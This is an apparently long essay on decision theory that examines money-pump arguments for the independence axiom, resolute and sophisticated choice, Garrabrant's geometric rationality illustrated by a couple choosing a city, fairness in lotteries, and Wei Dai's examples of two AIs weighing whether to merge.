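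A gambler can still have a definite reason for both preferences. Suppose she follows Buchak's theory of risk, gives a chance of p the weight r(p) = p / (2 − p), and values $5 million at 1.2. Then 1A is worth 1 to her and 1B is worth 0.82 × 1.2 = 0.98, so she prefers 1A. But 2A is worth 0.333 and 2B is worth 0.290 × 1.2 = 0.348, so she prefers 2B.

Yudkowsky's money pump works on her as follows.

1. An exploiter shows her a switch with two positions, A and B. It is at A. In a minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. In effect, she now holds 2A.
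2. He offers to move the switch to B for a penny. She prefers 2B to 2A, so she pays.
3. He tosses the coin and it lands tails. With the switch at B, she now has a 90% chance of $5 million.
4. He offers to move the switch back to A for another penny. She prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays again.

She gets her million, but she is two pennies poorer than if she had left the switch alone. If the coin had landed heads, she would have been one penny poorer. With millions at stake, he could have charged her much more.

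### What changes when the coin lands

Yudkowsky's gambler has "observed the coin and updated on its state" by the time she considers the fourth step. Her probability of tails has risen from 0.50 to 1, which doubles her chance of winning $5 million if the switch stays at B. She has also stopped counting the heads branch when she values her options, so she now compares 1A with 1B instead of 2A with 2B.

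She could make the first change without the second, which would make her an updateless agent. A gambler with the same preferences between lotteries could be certain that the coin landed tails, and agree that moving the switch would guarantee her a million, but still choose by asking which plan she would rather be carrying out. Leaving the switch at B after tails is part of a plan that amounts to 2B, while moving it back is part of a plan that amounts to 2A. She prefers 2B, so she leaves the switch at B and keeps her second penny.

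An unresponsive gambler, who sees tails but still gives heads a probability of 0.50, would also refuse to pay the second penny, because she still sees the choice as 2A against 2B. But unlike the updateless gambler, she would pay for a ticket that wins only if the coin in front of her landed heads.

Garrabrant places utility theory's mistake at this point in Yudkowsky's essay. He claims that every argument for utility he knows of makes agents stop caring about the worlds their observations rule out. This claim is about the second change, to what the gambler counts, and gives her no reason to doubt the coin. He argues that rational agents need not have utility functions, not that they can't. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the step he objects to as applying Bayesian updating to an agent's preferences as well as its beliefs.

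Garrabrant's claim covers every argument he knows of, including some that don't involve pennies. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses one of these, made by Benja Fallenstein in 2012. Suppose that one result of an experiment would make an action seem more attractive than it does now, and the other result would make it seem no less attractive. According to Fallenstein, the agent should then find the action more attractive already, and this requirement is equivalent to independence. Garrabrant's objection applies here too, because the argument assumes that the agent, after seeing one result, sets aside the other when judging the action.

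In a comment on the essay, a reader argues that independence follows from treating a lottery over lotteries as a single draw with the same overall chances. This argument doesn't mention observations, but it fails. The gambler with the risk weights treats compound lotteries this way, since she values 2B by its overall 45% chance of winning, and she still violates independence.

Yudkowsky says that the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, and that his own pump gives only a glimpse of the idea. Wald's theorem compares whole rules for responding to observations, so the agent doesn't have to forget any branch. But the theorem scores each rule by its average loss in each state of the world. Someone who doubts that a rational agent must value gambles by averages will not accept that scoring method, so the theorem can't persuade her.

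That leaves the intuition that a component shared by two options can't matter to the choice between them. This intuition doesn't depend on any observation, but it is hardly an argument for independence, since it just restates the axiom.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond turned the reasoning behind the pump into a theorem. His 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* represents decisions as trees whose branch points are choices, chance events with known probabilities, or uncertain states of the world. Hammond proves that an agent must satisfy independence if it is both dynamically consistent and forward-looking. A small tree is enough to show the core of the argument.

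1. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y when it chooses between them directly. Now put the choice behind a chance event. With probability 1 − p the agent gets Z, and with probability p it chooses between X and Y.
2. If it gets to choose, the branch leading to Z has closed. A forward-looking agent treats the choice as an ordinary one between X and Y, and takes X.
3. By dynamic consistency, taking X must also have been part of its best plan before the chance event.
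4. Before the event, a plan to take X amounts to the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z, and a plan to take Y amounts to pY + (1 − p)Z. So the agent prefers the first mixture to the second, as independence requires.

The fourth step also assumes that the agent cares about a plan's overall chances, not the stages in which chance operates. Hammond built this assumption into his stronger version of forward-looking choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen quotes Hammond in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) as requiring that the structure of the decision tree make no difference.

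An agent could reject this assumption instead of the other two. Suppose a gambler values the game by first working out what the tails branch is worth to her. She finds 1A better than 1B, so she prefers the switch at A both before and after the toss, and she never pays Yudkowsky's exploiter a penny. Yet if someone offers her 2A or 2B as a single draw, she takes 2B. Her preference between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million therefore depends on whether the game uses one random draw or two, which seems a strange thing to care about.

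In a later article, Hammond turned the implication into an equivalence. An agent can avoid consequences it could have predicted it would regret if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict form of the Sure Thing Principle.

Ghirardato's derivation of conditioning has the same two premises, but it assumes that the agent already maximises expected utility, whereas Hammond uses the premises to argue that an agent should. Because both arguments rely on these premises, neither applies to an agent that refuses to be forward-looking.

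### Why an expected-utility maximiser can forget the heads branch

Consider an agent that values $5 million at 1.2, like the gambler, but maximises expected utility. Before the toss, it values a plan at

0.50 × utility of what heads pays + 0.50 × expected utility of what it gets after tails.

After tails, the agent values 1A at 1 and 1B at 0.90 × 1.2 = 1.08. The table shows how the agent and the gambler value the two plans before the toss. In the second row, heads pays $1 million instead of nothing.

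| What heads pays | Agent: switch at A | Agent: switch at B | Gambler: switch at A | Gambler: switch at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| $1 million | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

For an expected-utility maximiser, the plan with the switch at B has an expected utility 0.04 higher than the plan with the switch at A. The payoff on heads doesn't affect this difference, because it adds the same amount to both plans. After tails, the agent can therefore drop the heads term and still rank A and B as it did before. Sarin and Wakker (1998) make the general point that such an agent is dynamically consistent because its later choices match its plans.

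The gambler's valuation doesn't split into a heads part and a tails part. When heads pays nothing, she prefers the switch at B. When heads pays $1 million, she prefers to leave it at A, which guarantees her $1 million. So by the standard she used before the toss, her best choice after tails depends on what heads would have paid, and ignoring the heads branch can change that choice.

So an expected-utility maximiser loses nothing by ignoring closed branches, and the theory explains why. But one premise of Hammond's argument is that agents may ignore those branches. Someone who accepts expected utility can't defend that premise to the gambler, who doesn't, by pointing out that a maximiser loses nothing. The argument is circular unless forward-looking choice has some other support.

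One commenter on the 2026 essay thinks the support is obvious, because an agent that isn't forward-looking makes a choice that satisfies its own preferences less well than another it could have made in the same circumstances. In the pump, the updateless gambler turns down a certain million that she could have had for a penny, and has a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. She does worse by her own preferences if, after tails, they are the ones she would have in a direct choice between 1A and 1B. If they are still about whole plans, she has made the choice that satisfies them best.

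### Resolute and sophisticated choice

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that Hammond's theorem makes independence sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps. An agent that violates independence has other ways to protect itself. It can use what McClennen calls resolute choice, picking the plan that looks best over the whole tree and carrying it out without reconsidering. Or it can use sophisticated choice, predicting what it will do at each later point, working backwards from the last choice, and choosing the best course that it will actually follow.

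Suppose the exploiter announces both offers in advance. The table shows what happens to the gambler if she considers each offer in isolation, and what happens if she is resolute or sophisticated.

| How she chooses | First offer | Second offer | Result if heads | Result if tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each offer in isolation | Pays | Pays | Loses 1 cent | $1 million, less 2 cents |
| Resolute | Pays | Refuses | Loses 1 cent | 90% chance of $5 million, less 1 cent |
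| Sophisticated | Refuses | Does not arise | Nothing | $1 million |

The resolute gambler pays the first penny because she wants 2B, and she gets it. But she gives up forward-looking choice, because after tails she declines a certain million that she would have chosen if she had come to the choice fresh.

The sophisticated gambler sees that if she moves the switch to B, she will pay to move it back if the coin lands tails. The first penny would buy her nothing, so she keeps it. She ends up with 2A for free, although beforehand she would have preferred to pay a penny for 2B.

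It is less clear which of Hammond's premises she has given up. The essay's author says in the comments that she is dynamically consistent, since she never abandons a plan she has adopted. But the plan she ranked highest in advance was to move the switch to B and leave it there, and she rejected it because she knew she wouldn't carry it out. If dynamic consistency means following the plan one ranked highest in advance, she lacks it. The structure of the tree also matters to her, because she gets 2A here but would take 2B in a direct choice between the two.

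### A pump for the agent with foresight

The essay originally said that sophisticated choosers were immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that an agent is money-pumped whenever it pays for something it could have kept for free, even if its trades don't form a circle. The author agreed and added a note saying that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

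Gustafsson gives a pump of this kind, which also works with the switch. This time the switch starts at B, so the gambler holds 2B. If the coin lands tails, the exploiter will offer to move the switch to A for free. Before the toss, he offers to lock it at B for a penny.

The sophisticated gambler knows that after tails she would accept the free move, which would turn her 2B into 2A. She prefers 2B less a penny to 2A, so she pays the exploiter a penny for the lock to protect her from her own later choice. Whichever way the coin lands, she is a penny worse off than if she had refused both offers. The resolute gambler refuses both offers and keeps 2B without paying.

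Some money pumps rely on the doubtful assumption that the agent will trust itself to choose rationally later even if it has just chosen irrationally. Gustafsson designed this one to avoid that assumption. The gambler's rational first move, paying for the lock, ends her part in the game, so the argument only requires that she trust her own rationality at points she can reach without choosing irrationally.

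Gustafsson then extends the argument to an agent that becomes indifferent instead of reversing its preference. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the mixture containing X and the one containing Y. We can reduce X by an amount of money small enough that the agent still prefers X to Y. The mixture containing X is now slightly worse, so the agent prefers the one containing Y. Its preference has now reversed, and the money pump applies. This step also assumes completeness, transitivity, and the principle that making one possible prize worse makes a lottery worse.

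Another commenter on the essay claimed that an exploiter could repeatedly take money from a sophisticated chooser by changing the incentives after each payment. The reply was that this works only if each new offer surprises the agent, and that an expected-utility maximiser with the same mistaken beliefs would lose money too. Gustafsson's pump doesn't depend on surprising the agent.

Gustafsson's argument does depend on forward-looking choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists this among its premises as Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point in a tree does not depend on parts of the tree the agent can no longer reach. Garrabrant's description therefore fits the argument exactly, but Gustafsson defends the premise and devotes a chapter to the agents that reject it.

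### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson asks how a resolute agent can stick to its plan. In Yudkowsky's money pump, the resolute gambler has paid her first penny, the coin has landed tails, and she can pay another penny to get a million for certain. If she faced this choice without an earlier plan, she would take the million.

Perhaps she prefers the million but follows her plan anyway, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about, so if she prefers, all things considered, to move the switch, she has no reason left to leave it alone. He considers a defence he finds in David Gauthier, that following the plan is better than what she could have expected if she had never adopted it. In the gambler's case, 2B was better than 2A. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the toss, when 2A was the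 alternative, but that after tails the alternative is a certain million, which she prefers.

Or perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants to move the switch. She then avoids losing money, but Gustafsson doesn't think this defends her original preferences, because something was wrong with them if she had to replace them to escape exploitation. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Changing her preferences also wasn't an option in the original problem. If it were, the exploiter could make it so costly that she wouldn't choose it, and she would still be open to exploitation.

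A third possibility is that once she has a plan, she can't depart from it. Gustafsson finds this hard to believe, since people can plainly break plans they have made. Ulysses needed ropes to keep to his. A gambler who could bind herself to a plan would, again, have an option that isn't in the exploiter's game.

Finally, she might care about keeping to plans for its own sake. A guaranteed million that she gets by breaking her plan would then be a different outcome from one that she gets in some other way, and she could prefer 1B to the first but not to the second. Gustafsson objects that if agents can distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices could be irrational, because some distinction would always explain it. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it requires indifference between, for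 example, having paid for something and having paid for something one could have kept for free.

Thornley raised the first two of these points in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, and the author replied that the essay is about an agent whose preferences concern its whole course through the tree and stay the same throughout. At the later point, this agent neither acts against its preferences nor revises them. It seems to be resisting temptation only if we assume that its real preference after tails must be the one it would have in a direct choice.

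I think this reply answers the charge that the gambler acts against her preferences. We know that she would choose 1A over 1B if nothing else were involved. But to infer that she prefers 1A after the coin lands tails, we have to assume that the heads branch no longer matters to her, which is the point in dispute. Gustafsson's objection works against a resolute agent that prefers the million but acts against that preference, not against one that still ranks whole plans.

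Resolute choice has its own difficulty, which another comment touches on: it relies on a special moment at which the agent fixes its plan. Suppose two gamblers have the same preferences, but one hears about the game before the toss and the other arrives just after the coin has landed tails, with the switch at B. The first leaves the switch where it is and the second pays a penny to move it, although they face the same switch, prizes and chances. If the second gambler should also count the heads branch because it was once possible, it is hard to say where she should stop, because most offers that people receive depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. Updateless decision theory deals with this by judging policies from a fixed starting point, regardless of when the agent arrives.

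### Keeping to a plan and violating independence

The 2026 essay argues that good decision-makers do violate independence, not just that agents may. Its main example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. This programme advises an agent to maximise the growth rate of its wealth over time instead of the average of its possible results.

The stake that maximises expected wealth can differ sharply from the one that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds. Suppose each round of a game has an even chance of increasing the money staked by 50% or reducing it by 40%. Someone who stakes everything each round gains 5% per round on average. But a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90, so over many rounds she will almost certainly be ruined. Her wealth grows fastest if she stakes a quarter of it each time, since a win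 and a loss then multiply it by 1.125 × 0.90 = 1.0125.

The essay describes this agent as a natural example of resolute choice, because it optimises its whole path and then keeps to the strategy. Critics in the comments pointed out that this doesn't show that the agent violates independence. Every dynamically consistent agent keeps to its plan, including every expected-utility maximiser. The essay would need a case in which the agent takes a different option from the one it would choose by evaluating its remaining options afresh. The staking game isn't such a case, because an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also stakes a quarter every time, and a fresh calculation after each round gives the same stake.

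The author replied that the two agents choose differently when gains and losses are fixed sums that do not grow with wealth. Suppose someone with $100 can win $60 or lose $50 on a fair coin. On the author's account, an agent following ergodicity economics values such bets by their average gain, which is $5 here, and accepts. The agent with logarithmic utility refuses, because the bet multiplies wealth by either 1.6 or 0.5, and the product of these is less than 1. The author adds that the part two gambles share can determine which valuation method applies, and so reverse the ergodicity-economics agent's preference between the parts that differ.

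Whether that violates independence depends on what counts as an outcome. The axiom is about lotteries over outcomes, and the author concedes that this agent could satisfy it if the outcomes included how wealth changes. Another commenter thinks that the agent violates completeness instead, because no single valuation method covers both kinds of bet. The essay's logical point about Hammond's theorem doesn't depend on this example, though. The gambler with the risk weights clearly violates independence, and if she is resolute, neither of the exploiter's schemes makes her pay for something she could have kept for free.

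The essay also defends the preferences that Allais described. In its version, people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The two pairs differ only in the payout in a shared 89% of cases, which is €1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The essay suggests that someone with a large safety net can take more risk with the rest. But as a critic noted, people here choose the safer option when the shared part pays €1 million and the riskier one when it pays nothing. The gambler does the same, preferring A when heads pays $1 million and B when it pays nothing. The essay's other explanation, that people value a guarantee and don't want to give it up, fits these choices better.

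Thornley offers an explanation that keeps the axiom. Someone who turns down a sure million and gets nothing will be bitterly disappointed, which makes the outcome worse than getting nothing without that disappointment. Once we include disappointment in the description of the outcomes, the preferences may not violate independence. The essay's author replies that if we redescribe the outcomes every time the axiom seems to be violated, it no longer rules anything out. A commenter suggested testing Thornley's explanation by having people choose gambles whose prizes go to someone else and never telling them the result. If they still showed the same pattern, disappointment could not be the reason. Neither the commenter nor Thornley knew of such a study.

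Violations of independence are also hard to detect by watching an agent keep to its plan. The expected-utility maximiser that values $5 million at 1.2 prefers 2B to 2A and 1B to 1A. In Yudkowsky's pump, both it and the resolute gambler pay the first penny to move the switch to B and refuse to pay the second. An observer can tell them apart only by offering each a direct choice between 1A and 1B, where the maximiser takes 1B and the gambler takes 1A.

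Several readers also pointed out that an updateless agent can satisfy independence. It can choose a policy once, before it observes anything, by ranking the possible policies by expected utility. That choice satisfies the axiom, even if some of the agent's later acts look odd to someone who considers only the branches still open. Garrabrant's criticism removes an argument for independence, since an agent that counts closed branches isn't vulnerable to the pump. But it doesn't show that such an agent would violate the axiom, or that it would do better by violating it.

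## Learning that an option is closed: the couple who keep their agreement

Garrabrant's main case against the independence axiom is a story about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California next week. He would much prefer California to either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston.

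They agree to move to California if Bob gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob gets what he most wants in 80% of cases, so they think it fair that Alice gets what she wants in the rest. A week later, Bob learns that he didn't get the job. Someone offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny, but they refuse and go to Atlanta.

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta. But they prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston, which violates the independence axiom.

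### Multiplying expected utilities

Garrabrant calls an agent like this couple geometrically rational. Such an agent has one or more utility functions, with values between 0 and 1, and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. To value a lottery L, it works out the expected utility of L under each function, raises the result to the power of that function's weight, and multiplies:

value of L = Π over i of [EUᵢ(L)]^wᵢ.

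This is a weighted geometric mean. An agent that puts all the weight on one function is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so geometric rationality is a weaker requirement than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Garrabrant doesn't give the couple utilities, but the figures below fit his story. If Alice and Bob have equal weight, the value of a lottery is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking, so the table shows only the product.

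| Option | Bob | Alice | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| California | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.2132 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.184 |

The product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities rises when one person's proportional gain is larger than the other's proportional loss. If California is ruled out, choosing Atlanta over Boston multiplies Alice's utility by 2.5 but divides Bob's by 6, so the product falls. With an 80% chance of California, the same choice raises Alice's expected utility by 30% and lowers Bob's by only 11%, because most of his expected utility comes from California. On these figures, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above about 26%.

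If the couple added their utilities, they would prefer Boston both on its own (0.80 to 0.60) and as the fallback (1.12 to 1.08). California would contribute 0.96 to both policies, so it would not affect their choice.

In the table, the couple also value an 80% chance of California, with Atlanta as the fallback, above California for certain. An expected-utility maximiser never ranks a lottery above every one of its prizes, but a geometrically rational agent can, because a lottery lets it divide the good outcomes between people who want different things.

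### What the couple ignore

Alice and Bob believe the news about the job. They cancel the movers for California, whereas someone like the unresponsive player would still give California a probability of 0.80. They would also respond if the news were relevant to the other two cities. If the employer had turned Bob down because a slump was about to hit Atlanta, they might well go to Boston, and a careful plan would have allowed for that.

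They do not let the closing of California change their ranking of the remaining options. A couple who multiplied their expected utilities but looked only forward would drop California from the calculation, compare 0.05 with 0.12, and pay the penny. This second couple would then arrive in Boston a penny poorer than if they had agreed on Boston as the fallback, which they were free to do.

An expected-utility maximiser would also keep its ranking of the other two cities, unless the news was evidence about them, because that ranking never depended on California. The essay *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that the couple's reason is different. Alice and Bob stay with Atlanta to be fair to each other, which requires them to remember that California was possible.

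Garrabrant also considers a version with no agreement. The couple have accepted the job and never discussed Atlanta or Boston. Then the job's funding disappears overnight and the employer withdraws the offer. Garrabrant thinks they might ask what they would have agreed if they had considered this possibility in advance, and go to Atlanta on that basis.

The answer depends on how far back they look. The night before, when California seemed 99% certain, Atlanta would have been the slightly better fallback, by 0.2012 to 0.1992. A year earlier, when they might have given California a 5% chance, they would have chosen Boston. Resolute choice has the same difficulty about when an agent fixes its plan, but the difficulty is worse here because the couple never made one.

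### Fairness in the distribution of chances

The couple's reason for keeping the agreement is an old one in economics. In 1967 Peter Diamond described someone who must give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people. Even if they didn't mind who got the good, many people in this position would toss a coin, because the toss gives both a chance. If only the final outcomes matter, tossing the coin can't be better than giving the good to one of them.

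Most theories that allow this preference conflict with independence. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* formalises Diamond's example and finds that even very weak requirements of fairness in advance are inconsistent with independence. The conflict is therefore not specific to Garrabrant's choice of multiplication.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, ask whether a fair person can keep to such a plan after the coin has landed. In their example, she can give the good to R, or toss a coin between B and G at a small loss to whoever wins. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once B has won the toss, giving the good to R would avoid the loss, and there are no chances left to spread, so someone who looks only forward would give it to R.

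Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a chance can be a benefit in itself, and that B and G received this benefit before the toss. If the decision maker then gives the good to R, she takes that benefit back, so after the toss she has a reason to do what she planned.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to Alice. The agreement raises her expected utility from 0.20 to 0.26, and all of that gain comes from the cases in which California falls through. If the couple would switch to Boston in those cases, Alice never had a chance of living in Atlanta, and Bob gave up nothing for his 80% chance of California.

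However, Bradley and Stefánsson's defence is about objective chances, which they distinguish from an agent's degrees of belief. A fair coin gives B an objective chance, whereas Alice and Bob's 80% is an estimate. If the employer had already decided to hire someone else, it is less clear that Bob ever had the benefit he is supposed to be giving something up for.

Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, describe a game in which someone might accept a bad result for the couple's reason. A random device gives a whole pie to either a responder or a second player who makes no decisions, with equal probability. The responder can accept the result, or reject it and leave both with nothing. If the second player gets the pie, a responder who judges only the result may reject it as unfair, but one who judges the process accepts it because she had an equal chance of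 getting the pie. Trautmann and Wakker conclude that anyone who cares about the process in this way must give up either forward-looking choice or dynamic consistency.

They expect people often to give up dynamic consistency, since the actual division catches their attention after the draw. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, found this pattern in an experiment. For example, people might be asked to divide ten blue lottery tickets between two households, when giving all ten to household B would even out the chances. Most give B all ten. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and can divide the blue tickets again, most split them equally. Subjects in the experiment also most commonly chose what was fair in advance and then switched to what was fair given the news.

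So people often recalculate when some possibilities close. That makes Alice and Bob unusual, but the experiment can't show whether they are wrong. Andreoni and colleagues point out that someone who follows a rule of fairness instead of judging by consequences can revise the division without being inconsistent.

### What "prefers Boston" means after the news

One reader of Garrabrant's example finds it unclear in what sense the couple prefer Boston. They say they prefer it to Atlanta, and both cities are available, yet they refuse to pay a penny to switch.

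Garrabrant replies that the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but prefer the policy with Atlanta to the policy with Boston when California is also possible. Atlanta alone would not be fair to Bob, but a good chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback would be. After learning that California is closed, they still act on their preference between the policies and go to Atlanta. They still prefer Boston in the sense that they would go there if California had never been possible, but that preference does not describe the choice they now face.

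Another critic says that Bob still wants Boston, and that the agreement has merely changed his options. He can now have "Boston and upset Alice" or "Atlanta and don't upset Alice", and he prefers the second. This would explain the couple's behaviour without violating independence. Garrabrant answers that he is talking about the couple's preferences. The critic's account also doesn't fit the version in which the couple never made an agreement, because Bob then has no promise to break.

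### Utilities that depend on the job offer

A third critic proposes giving the couple a single utility function and including the job offer in the description of each outcome. Roughly, the function follows Bob's wishes if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't. The couple then go to California or Atlanta simply because that choice has the highest utility in the circumstances. They satisfy independence and can ignore closed branches.

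This function gives the right answer in Garrabrant's story but differs from the product rule in other cases. Suppose the chance of California had been 10%. The policy with Boston as the fallback would then be worth 0.128 and the policy with Atlanta 0.089, so under the product rule the couple would go to Boston if the offer didn't come. Under the critic's function they would go to Atlanta, because the function depends on whether the offer came and not on how likely it was. To match the product rule, the outcomes would have to include the earlier probability as well.

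The critic would probably not regard this as a defect. He finds it strange for an agent's preferences to depend on its own beliefs, and thinks agents should care about events, even if differently in different circumstances. So he is recommending that the couple have other preferences.

Bradley and Stefánsson are willing to include chances in the outcomes, but they don't insist on it. The fair decision maker's behaviour violates forward-looking choice if the outcomes specify only who gets the good, but the same behaviour satisfies it, at least formally, if they also include the chances each person had. Adding detail to the outcomes has a drawback, though, because it can make almost any behaviour fit the axioms.

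### Paying Alice to accept Boston

Bob would gain more from Boston than Alice would lose. A commenter therefore suggests that they agree on Boston as the fallback, with Bob compensating Alice if they end up there, which would leave both better off.

The commenter is right if Bob can transfer utility to Alice without loss. Boston gives Bob 0.60 and Alice 0.20. If he hands over 0.35, he has 0.25 and she has 0.55, which is better for both than the 0.10 and 0.50 they would get in Atlanta. The product rule then also ranks Boston higher. For a given total, the product is largest when the two shares are equal, so Boston is worth 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and Atlanta 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. With the chance of California added, the policy with Boston still scores higher, at 0.56² against 0.54². The couple now rank everything by total utility, so they no longer violate independence.

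Garrabrant accepts this. He says that if the couple can make arbitrary transfers at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate whoever loses. He chose a big decision so that compensation would not obviously be possible. Bob can do more of the housework, but that may not make up for a lifetime in the wrong city.

On the figures above, Boston is worth 0.50 more than Atlanta to Bob and 0.30 less to Alice, so he can compensate her only if at least 60% of what he gives up reaches her. The example therefore depends on the benefits being hard to share, which is not true of many decisions between people who can pay each other.

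### Whether a couple can have preferences

The commenter who suggested compensation also denies that the couple have preferences in the relevant sense. On this view, they have a procedure for making decisions together. A procedure can be useful because it gives people good incentives or is practical to run, even if it lacks properties we expect of a person's preferences. It would then be a mistake to use the couple's procedure to argue against the axioms of rational preference.

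The commenter supports this with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

No fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities can explain their choices. If they count Alice's utility twice, California scores 1.4, Atlanta 1.1 and Boston 1.0. They then choose Atlanta when California falls through, as they do in the story, but they would also choose it if California had never been possible. With equal weights, they choose Boston in both cases. Boston and Atlanta are tied when Alice's weight is 5/3 of Bob's. At any weight, the ranking of the two cities doesn't depend on the chance of California.

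But the theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy independence, so it can't show that they should. Diamond's coin toss example was an objection to this assumption.

Garrabrant asks the commenter why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple cannot. He used a couple because it makes the wish for fairness easy to see, and he thinks an individual can reasonably treat her own conflicting preferences the same way. Someone torn between a quiet life and an adventurous one might let the quiet side have its way now because the adventurous side had a good chance of something better. Whether this is fairness or just an attachment to the past depends on whether parts of a person can have claims against each other, as Alice has a claim against Bob.

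Garrabrant recommends multiplication for only some parts of a mind. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes an agent with ten parts that each care about a different resource. If the agent can obtain only one resource at a time, the product rule may require it to pick each with equal probability, so it never concentrates on anything. Garrabrant proposes grouping some parts into ordinary expected-utility maximisers, within which fairness isn't required.

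Multiplying utilities has a problem that adding them avoids. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 0.30 to all of Alice's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged. But it changes what the couple do, because the product becomes 0.82 × 0.56 = 0.4592 with Atlanta as the fallback and 0.92 × 0.50 = 0.46 with Boston, which makes Boston the better fallback. Rescaling Alice's utilities doesn't cause this problem, since doubling them all doubles every product and leaves the ranking the same.

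*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats the zero point as a serious open problem. The standard solution comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which measures each person's gain relative to what she would get without an agreement, rules out any deal that leaves someone worse off than that, and multiplies the gains. What happens if talks fail may be clear for two firms negotiating a contract, but it is harder to say for a married couple, and Garrabrant's story does not specify it.

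### Two AIs that cannot share the universe

Wei Dai had described a similar conflict between fairness and expected utility years before Garrabrant wrote about the couple. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs wanting to cooperate might prefer merging to trading. To merge, they would build a third AI to pursue the aims of both and hand over their resources to it. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai pointed out that two expected-utility maximisers might refuse to merge into a third.

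One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a destructive war or taking half each.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI merge into a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, and that it could succeed at paperclips with probability 0.98 or at staples with probability 0.97. It would always make paperclips, so a staple AI that knew these figures in advance would refuse to merge. Both AIs would agree to a successor that chose between the two goals at random, with roughly equal chances. But to prefer choosing this way, the successor would have to value the lottery above pursuing either goal for certain, which an expected-utility maximiser can't do.

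The product rule can rank a lottery above both of its outcomes. Making only paperclips is worth 0.98 × 0 = 0 and making only staples is worth 0 × 0.97 = 0, but an even lottery between the two is worth 0.49 × 0.485 ≈ 0.24.

Dai's requirement of nearly equal chances assumes the AIs are about equally strong. A reader pointed out that the terms should depend on how each would do in a war. Suppose the paperclip AI would have a 50% chance of winning and the staple AI 30%, and otherwise they would destroy too much for either to succeed. If a merged AI could be sure of reaching whichever goal it pursued, Nash's rule would give paperclips a 60% chance and staples 40%, so merging would raise each AI's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

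Another reader thinks there is a simple solution. The two AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and only then build the successor, with the winner's utility function. Both get the chance they wanted, and the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

This answers the paperclip example if the AIs can bind themselves to the result. It works because the successor has no reason to reconsider that result. A successor that kept both utility functions, multiplied their expected values and considered only future outcomes would never stop tossing the coin. If the coin landed on paperclips, the successor would value making them at 0 and tossing again at about 0.24.

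Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a fair agent should stop after one toss. If it tosses again whenever the first toss favours paperclips, and accepts the result otherwise, the overall chances become 1/4 for paperclips and 3/4 for staples. The agent can see that the second toss would be unfair only if it counts the branch in which the first toss favoured staples. Alice and Bob are in this position, because both are still there, with their different wishes, when the news about California arrives.

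Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Both AIs value the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident that it knows the combination, but their different priors lead them to different combinations. If they stay separate, each makes an attempt and expects 0.90 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an AI with the average of their priors, it gives each combination a probability of 0.45. An attempt is then worth 1.35, less than the 2 it could get by using the dollar elsewhere, so it tries neither. The two AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

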